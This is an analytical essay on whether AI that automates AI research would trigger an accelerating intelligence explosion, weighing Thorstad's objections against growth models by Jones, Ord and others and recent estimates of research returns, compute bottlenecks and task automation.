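Thorstad disputes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which says that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it exceeds humans by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence will grow in this way.

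He starts by giving the hypothesis a low probability until strong evidence supports it, because sustained growth of this kind is rare. World population shows how an accelerating trend can mislead. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

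*Rebooting the singularity* answers partly by distinguishing a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and arguing that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether to worry, but it does not defend the strong version, which Thorstad attacks. For that version, the paper also offers empirical evidence and a growth model. Claiming a hundredfold improvement over 49 generations requires much more evidence than claiming that a single system could compress five years of research into one.

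Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easier discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. An AI may avoid one cause of the decline, the years people need to learn what others already know. But Thorstad attributes the decline mainly to the difficulty of the remaining problems, which is the same whoever works on them.

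Even so, progress doesn't have to slow when problems get harder. Transistor counts kept doubling through the eighteenfold fall in productivity because research effort grew to match. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper pointed out that standard growth models can accelerate despite strong diminishing returns, provided AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. Someone replied that Thorstad never treats diminishing returns as decisive, only as a reason to demand a strong argument on the other side. Both comments can be right, since whether progress accelerates depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which economists have tried to estimate.

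Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In research, that tenth might be building factories or waiting for experiments. A commenter on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI research can partly replace one another. Researchers who are short of data can look for methods that need less of it, and those who are short of new methods can train larger models. This substitution makes it less likely that a single bottleneck would stop progress, though present AI research may have several at once. A tenfold limit also doesn't rule out an explosion, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

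There are also physical constraints. Chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad concludes that every route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human minds are near them, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued for a nearer limit, on the grounds that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a superintelligence could belong to it too. It is hard to deny that progress will eventually meet limits, but Thorstad's conclusion leaves open whether they are just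 above human intelligence or very far beyond it.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

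Whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten times the opponent's expected score, and a player rated 800 points above has a hundred times. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of the player's expected score to a fixed opponent's. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same point against believers in an intelligence explosion, noting that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers also admits that his argument fails on some rescaled measures, and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions.

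So neither Thorstad's linear gains nor a curve that bends upwards would settle whether an explosion would happen. Scale matters less if we measure how long a system takes to produce the next agreed improvement. Changing the scale can make a doubling of intelligence look like a fixed step, but it doesn't change how long the improvement takes.

### Compilers, culture and data

The writer Ted Chiang gives the compiler as an example of software that can process itself but soon stops improving. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces fast programs. They have to translate it with their old one, so at first it runs slowly. They then feed the new compiler its own source code, and it produces a faster copy of itself. Repeating this step changes nothing, because the same rules applied to the same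 text give the same result. Somebody has to write a better compiler to get any further gain.

The example shows that applying a system to itself can bring a single gain and then nothing. It carries over to AI only if the AI, like the compiler, follows fixed rules and contributes no new ideas. A system that could invent and test new ways of producing fast code would also do the programmers' work. AI has already done a little of this, such as finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. That discovery weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI can keep making such discoveries, and a search among new ideas can also stop producing improvements.

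Chollet's 2017 point that clever people depend on their civilisation is also relevant to whether each system would improve on the last. A gifted child raised among people without writing or mathematics will not invent modern physics. On this view, a better processor in the same surroundings might achieve little more than its predecessor, and abilities would grow only as fast as the civilisation around them.

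Several of Chalmers's commentators had made related points years earlier, two of them stressing embodiment and culture. Chalmers answered that designers can give a system a body or place it among other intelligent systems. This is a good answer to part of the objection. Each new AI can start with the written record of human culture, which no person can absorb in a lifetime, and thousands of copies could add to that record and share it at once. But the objection still applies to the pace of improvement. If progress comes mainly from the surroundings, improving the mind alone will bring shrinking returns until the tools, institutions and experiments catch up.

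Sebastian Benthall makes the narrower argument against Bostrom that predictions are limited by data as well as by algorithms. For example, if half of a large population supports a proposal, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates that share with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Halving that error takes 4,000 people, however intelligent the pollster, if their answers are the only information available. A system might rewrite its algorithms overnight, but once they extract nearly everything the data contains, further rewriting achieves almost nothing and recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, rises sharply.

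A more intelligent system can respond by choosing better data. It can ask more revealing questions, combine sources that nobody had connected, or design an experiment that distinguishes between two theories. In mathematics and much of programming, it can also generate problems and check the answers without new observations. Benthall's limit applies most strongly to subjects where new facts come slowly from observing the world, such as the long-term effects of a drug. AI research lies between mathematics and medicine, because much of it happens inside computers but its experiments still take time and chips.

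### Ability against difficulty

These arguments do not settle whether each superintelligence would build one that is better by a worthwhile margin. Chalmers relies on an assumption about proportionality, which he supports with one example. His critics give good reasons to expect that building a better one would get harder, but they do not show whether the difficulty would rise faster than the ability to deal with it.

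The definition of superintelligence doesn't determine either side of that comparison, but researchers can estimate both. They could choose a measurable doubling, such as a doubling in training efficiency, which halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. They would then estimate how much more research effort the next doubling takes than the last, and how much more research effort the improved AI supplies. Suppose each doubling lets the same chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times the effort, it will take three-quarters as long as the last one, and progress will speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If it needs three times the effort, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down even though every system is better than its maker.

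## When would AI research done by AI speed itself up?

Economists have an equation, devised to explain economic growth, that compares research effort with the difficulty of finding new ideas. The simplest way to apply it to AI is to assume that AI does all AI research and that the amount of compute stays fixed. Neither assumption is true today, but together they isolate the feedback loop from everything else that drives AI progress, such as new data centres and new staff.

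### Jones's equation for ideas

The equation's measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings.

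In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas. With L for the amount of research labour, it says:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect". Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in Jones's model.

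The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of human researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so that rate falls whenever β is above zero. With β at 0.5, it falls by 29 per cent per doubling.

For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort doubles A twice. Jones thought that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that the growing population had kept technology advancing.

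Bostrom's formula, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is this equation with λ equal to 1. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to a β of 1, and his most dramatic scenario, in which recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, to a β of 0. Jones's version also allows for cases where doubling the effort less than doubles the progress.

### When AI supplies the labour

Human populations grow slowly, but the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as software improves. With C for the compute that runs them, Ord's measure of AI labour is:

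L = C × A

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

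The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and better software accounts for a substantial part of the decline. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

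Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, the growth rate can change only through the last term. Progress accelerates when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1, because the growth rate then rises as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows.

Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. It also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

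In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, λ is 1, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7. When each doubling takes three times as much effort, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63.

### Three cases worked by hand

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25 and λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so ten doublings of A double the growth rate. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8 and a λ − β of −0.1, so ten doublings of A halve the growth rate. If λ and β are equal, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant.

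The table adds how long this takes if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | r | Growth rate after ten doublings | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | Twice as high | 7 per cent shorter | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The same | The same length | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Half as high | 7 per cent longer | 13.9 years |

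Ten doublings make A about a thousand times higher in every row. Even in the slowing case, AI would become that much more efficient in 14 years. In the accelerating case, progress takes seven and a half years to double in speed, which few people would call an explosion. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, but being slightly above 1 makes little practical difference for years.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly the pace changes depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 1.25 and β at 1, r is again 1.25, but the difference is 0.25 instead of 0.1. The growth rate now doubles after four doublings of A rather than ten, which takes 3.1 years instead of 7.5.

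Here r always means λ/β, but not all authors define it the same way. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. His r is also above 1 exactly when progress accelerates, but in the first row of the table it would be 1.1 instead of 1.25.

In this equation, A also becomes infinite by some finite date if r stays above 1. No real process could do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

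### What chips and crops say about r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate r from history. When a field improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of its results divided by the growth rate of its research effort.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They found the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites.

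This shows only that β is above zero, and r could still be above 1. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though economists often cite this industry as an example of diminishing returns.

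Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but this did not cause runaway acceleration because people still did the research, and the workforce grew only as fast as companies could hire and pay them. A high r produces acceleration only if the improved product also supplies the research labour.

Cunningham and colleagues say that these traditional industries do not meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. This does not contradict the figure of 5, because they assume that the research workforce stays the same size. Progress can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They report that studies of software, including AI algorithms, find the same result when AI does not contribute to AI research.

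The chip figure is also too high to apply to AI. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. When compute is fixed, only labour grows, and r is lower for labour alone than for all inputs together. Transistor counts may be a poor guide to algorithms, so researchers have tried to estimate r for AI itself.

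### Estimates for AI

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the main attempts to answer this question, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research and argued that they were high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated AI research. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper published by Forethought, both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had relied on separate measurements.

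Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort in each field by counting published papers in a public research database, and measured results using earlier estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had improved.

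Those earlier estimates give only one average growth rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. They took this method from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, so their work is not fully independent of the earlier estimates either.

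The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there fit both acceleration and a clear slowdown.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from another. For example, modern language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and were largely inspired by work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language.

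Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single company, OpenAI, from late 2022 onwards. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. To combine the two, they gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on how OpenAI divided its research budget between chips and people. They estimated that training efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.59 times a year while research input doubled about 1.66 times, which implies an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

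This second figure depends heavily on how fast software has improved, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole process of making a model. With the same inputs, tenfold growth would imply an r of about 2.0. So uncertainty about this one growth rate is enough to move r across the threshold.

The company figures also leave out academic research, which OpenAI uses freely. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of total research effort and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which again suggests that r is higher than estimated.

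Growth in compute is the most serious source of bias in the other direction. All these estimates cover years in which AI companies were buying enormous numbers of chips, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Chan and colleagues accept that some of the progress attributed to software in historical data may therefore have come from more chips, or have been possible only with them. If so, r would be lower in a period of fixed compute than the estimates suggest.

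Together, the estimates make it plausible that r is above 1. For language models, this is somewhat more likely than not if the paper counts are a fair measure of effort. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They average the central estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The ratio λ/β, or r, is about 1.39, and the difference λ − β is 0.39.

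Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of A, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.

For the first doubling they use recent estimates that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on. The total for nine doublings is:

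4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, software would be improving ten times as fast as it does now, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra researchers helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. Jones's model assumes the opposite. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and say in a footnote that the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well. They hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable.

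The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β, which can change while r stays the same. The next table varies λ and β while holding r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | λ − β | Increase in A before the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | about 370-fold | 17 months |
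| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | about 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 | about 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | about 15 million-fold | 44 months |

With a λ of 1, the highest value that Jones's model allows, the tenfold pace arrives about six months later than Chan and colleagues calculate. With a λ of 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years. That would still be a remarkable acceleration, but it would require algorithms to become 15 million times more efficient, and nobody knows whether that is possible. A lower λ therefore also makes it more likely that progress will hit a limit before reaching the tenfold pace.

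The starting pace is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that when AI research becomes fully automated, software will be improving exactly as fast as it does today. If millions of AI researchers replaced a few thousand people overnight, the pace should jump at once and reach the tenfold mark sooner. But companies have reached today's pace while adding chips and staff every year, so with compute fixed, the first doubling might take longer than 4.5 months. Every later doubling would lengthen in proportion, so if the first took nine months, reaching the tenfold pace would take nearly three years.

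"Ten times as fast" also refers to software alone. Forethought assumes in its model that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If that is right and compute stops growing, software progress that is ten times as fast would make AI progress as a whole only five times as fast. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about ten weeks instead of five.

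Lastly, the calculation uses central estimates and assumes that r stays constant. At the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's intervals for two of the three fields, r is below 1 and the pace never rises. Chan and colleagues state these conditions, including that no other bottleneck emerges, and call the evidence preliminary. The figure of a year and a half is best read as one possible outcome of the model, not a forecast of when acceleration would happen. It shows that acceleration could be fast if r is well above 1.

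### More researchers or better ones?

Deriving the condition r > 1 from Jones's equation requires assuming that the AI workforce doubles whenever A doubles. This is true by definition if A measures how efficiently finished models run, because doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But in this version of the model, the AI researchers only increase in number and never get cleverer.

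Ord therefore says that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He considers it "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. An AI that could make itself more efficient could also work on making itself more intelligent. Having this second option cannot make the outcome worse, and the AI would presumably do best by combining the two.

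This is a good argument about the model, but it does not apply to the estimates of r. Those estimates measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model, while the lower bound concerns how much less it takes to *run* one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency. If the compute needed to run models is harder to reduce than the compute needed to train them, r for the labour explosion could be below 1 even though the published estimates are above it.

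Alternatively, A can stand for training efficiency, as it does in the estimates. When training efficiency rises, developers with a fixed stock of chips can train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. To use the same equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency produces an AI that contributes the equivalent of twice as much research labour, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

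Ho and Whitfill generalize the relationship by making the effective workforce proportional to A^c, where c is a constant. Progress then accelerates if c × λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1/c. If doubling training efficiency makes an AI's research worth only 1.5 times as much, c is about 0.58 and r has to exceed 1.7. Only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates is that high. If the doubling makes the research worth three times as much, c is about 1.58 and r only has to exceed 0.63. The result therefore depends as much on c as on r, and there is hardly any data on c.

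Quantity may not be able to replace quality in research. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world, since GPT-2 cannot do research. Chan and colleagues similarly observe that a huge number of mediocre human researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

This objection weakens the case for a labour explosion. If copies of the same AI soon run out of different things to try, λ is low, and doubling their number achieves little. The critic who expected a company of identical researchers to become a "groupthink factory" in effect predicted a low λ. Ord's lower bound could still be correct, but it would be very low.

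The same objection has the opposite effect for gains in ability. If one excellent researcher is worth more than any number of average ones, then a more capable AI adds more to the research effort than the model assumes, and c is above 1. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason why the true returns might be higher than the estimates.

However, greater intelligence may be harder to produce than greater efficiency. Ho and Whitfill suggest that measuring research results by intelligence instead of training efficiency would show much slower growth for the same effort, which would lower r. So intelligence might matter more for research but also be harder to increase, and it is unknown which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues say these "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood and suggest directly measuring how much a gain in AI capabilities adds to research, without first working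 out why.

The equation also places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some discoveries have to come before others and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. If λ is 0.5, the equation implies that a ten-thousandfold increase in the workforce would immediately make progress a hundred times faster. With enough researchers, years of progress would take minutes. Economists have tested the equation on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, while an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation is therefore a more reliable guide to whether progress would begin to accelerate than to how fast it would eventually become.

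## Could missing skills, compute or data stop the loop?

When applied to AI, Jones's equation assumes that AI can do every part of AI research and that research needs only labour. Both assumptions make acceleration seem more likely. An AI might write excellent code but choose its research projects badly, and even a perfect researcher needs chips to test ideas and data to train models. A shortage of skills, chips or data could slow progress even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

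### Tasks that only people can do

Jones's equation allows enough copies of a weak AI to replace a more capable one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and so proposes a model in which no number of copies can make up for a missing skill.

His model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability, written α (alpha), is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The number of human researchers, L, and the amount of compute stay fixed. Progress then follows Jones's equation, with research output, R, in place of labour.

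R also depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which determines how much extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task is useless unless every other task keeps up. Extra work helps more as σ gets closer to 1. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli mainly uses 0.61, which he takes from a model of automation across the economy.

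Now suppose that AI labour became unlimited. All the human researchers would move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and those tasks would set a ceiling:

highest possible research output = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, which doubles research output. Abundant AI work on the other half then roughly triples that, so output can reach at most about 5.9 times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

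These ceilings depend heavily on σ, as the table shows.

| σ | Ceiling if AI can do half the tasks | Ceiling if AI can do nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | 370 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | 760,000 times |

The top row gives the same tenfold limit as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which assumes that no task can substitute for another. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, so an AI that could do nine tenths of the research might reach a limit almost at once or face practically no limit.

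A real AI workforce is limited, and the first additions to it bring most of the benefit. If σ is 0.61 and AI can do half the tasks, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce raises research output to 4.3 times its original level. Increasing AI labour to a hundred times the human workforce raises output only to 5.5 times its original level, because the ceiling is close.

More capability also stops helping if there is too little AI labour. With AI labour at ten times the human workforce, raising the share of tasks it can do from 50 to 90 per cent lifts output from 4.3 times to about 11 times the human level. Raising it to 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because people and AI together supply only eleven times the original labour, and letting the AI do more tasks just spreads that labour differently.

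For progress to keep accelerating, both quantities therefore have to improve fast enough:

efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. The efficiency condition requires each round of progress to enlarge the AI workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. If η is 1, this is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. The capability condition requires each round to raise the human ceiling by more than enough to offset that difficulty. It is easier to meet when σ is high, because a small reduction in the human-only share then raises the ceiling a lot.

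Gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability can't replace each other. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone leaves a fixed AI workforce to take on more and more tasks as ideas keep getting harder to find.

In this model, AI research is never fully automated, but progress can still accelerate if the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. If AI can do every task, the ceiling disappears and only the efficiency condition remains. A superintelligence in Good's sense can do every task by definition. Missing skills can hold back the systems that come before it, or a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if its few weak areas include part of AI research.

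### Estimating the two conditions

Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio of growth rates that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, this is the usual way of estimating r. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled slightly more often than the workforce, which gives returns of 1.07.

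Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

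He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses the times people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On that estimate, each time the horizon doubles, AI can do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 40 per cent of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 16 per cent and another to about 6 per cent. He counts only 46 per cent of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from more training compute, which his scenario holds fixed.

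These figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. To allow for uncertainty, he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Capability returns had a median of 2.01, and 95 per cent of the draws lay between 0.60 and 8.22. For efficiency returns, 95 per cent lay between 0.45 and 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, producing self-sustaining acceleration. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its returns were lower than capability's in 80 per cent of draws. Acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest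 efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of over an hour cuts it to about 30 per cent, which lowers capability returns to 1.4. Keeping the 60 per cent figure but setting σ to 0 lowers them to 1.3. With both changes they drop to 0.5, and the condition fails.

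METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, while much research has neither. A system that completes half of the day-long tasks in the test may still fail at many shorter ones in a real laboratory. This has a limited effect on the calculation, because the conditions depend only on growth rates, and horizons measured at 80 per cent reliability have grown as fast as those measured at 50 per cent. The effect would be larger if AI did not get better at some tasks, such as judging which line of research is worth a year's work, as its time horizon grew.

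Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training cannot slow anything down in it. He acknowledges that a lack of compute for experiments may be one of the biggest obstacles to acceleration.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A larger research workforce could design each experiment more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them, but it would still need compute to run the remaining tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can make up for scarce research compute.

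They estimate another elasticity of substitution, between labour and research compute. If the two start with equal weight and labour increases a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, effective research effort rises about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58. It only doubles with an elasticity of 0.5, and doesn't rise with an elasticity of zero.

If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, just as it does when labour is the only input. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration requires a negative β, which would speed up progress even without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, so they think a software-driven intelligence explosion depends largely on whether the elasticity is above 1.

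They infer the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are easy to substitute for each other. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, combining headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of the compute used for published models.

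One version of the analysis measures research compute by the raw number of calculations. It gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labour can replace compute quite easily.

The other version counts how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. As those largest models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

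Both results come from companies spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. Raw computing was getting cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share is a sign that companies could easily substitute it for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. When compute is measured in these experiments, the growing share suggests that companies could not do without it.

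Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two, and their data are too weak to show which is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

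Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The estimate of 2.58 is not robust either. It fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the original, but in their own model a value below the threshold rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

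The main disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size became as informative as one at a tenth, the same chips could run a hundred times as many useful tests. AI could also work on improving extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu assume in their model that the ability to extrapolate stays constant, so they leave out one of the most promising ways around the compute limit.

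### Improvements that work only at large scale

Even if AI researchers found a better algorithm without many experiments, they might lack the training compute to benefit from it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where the efficiency gains of that period came from.

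Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same standard. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Combining all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

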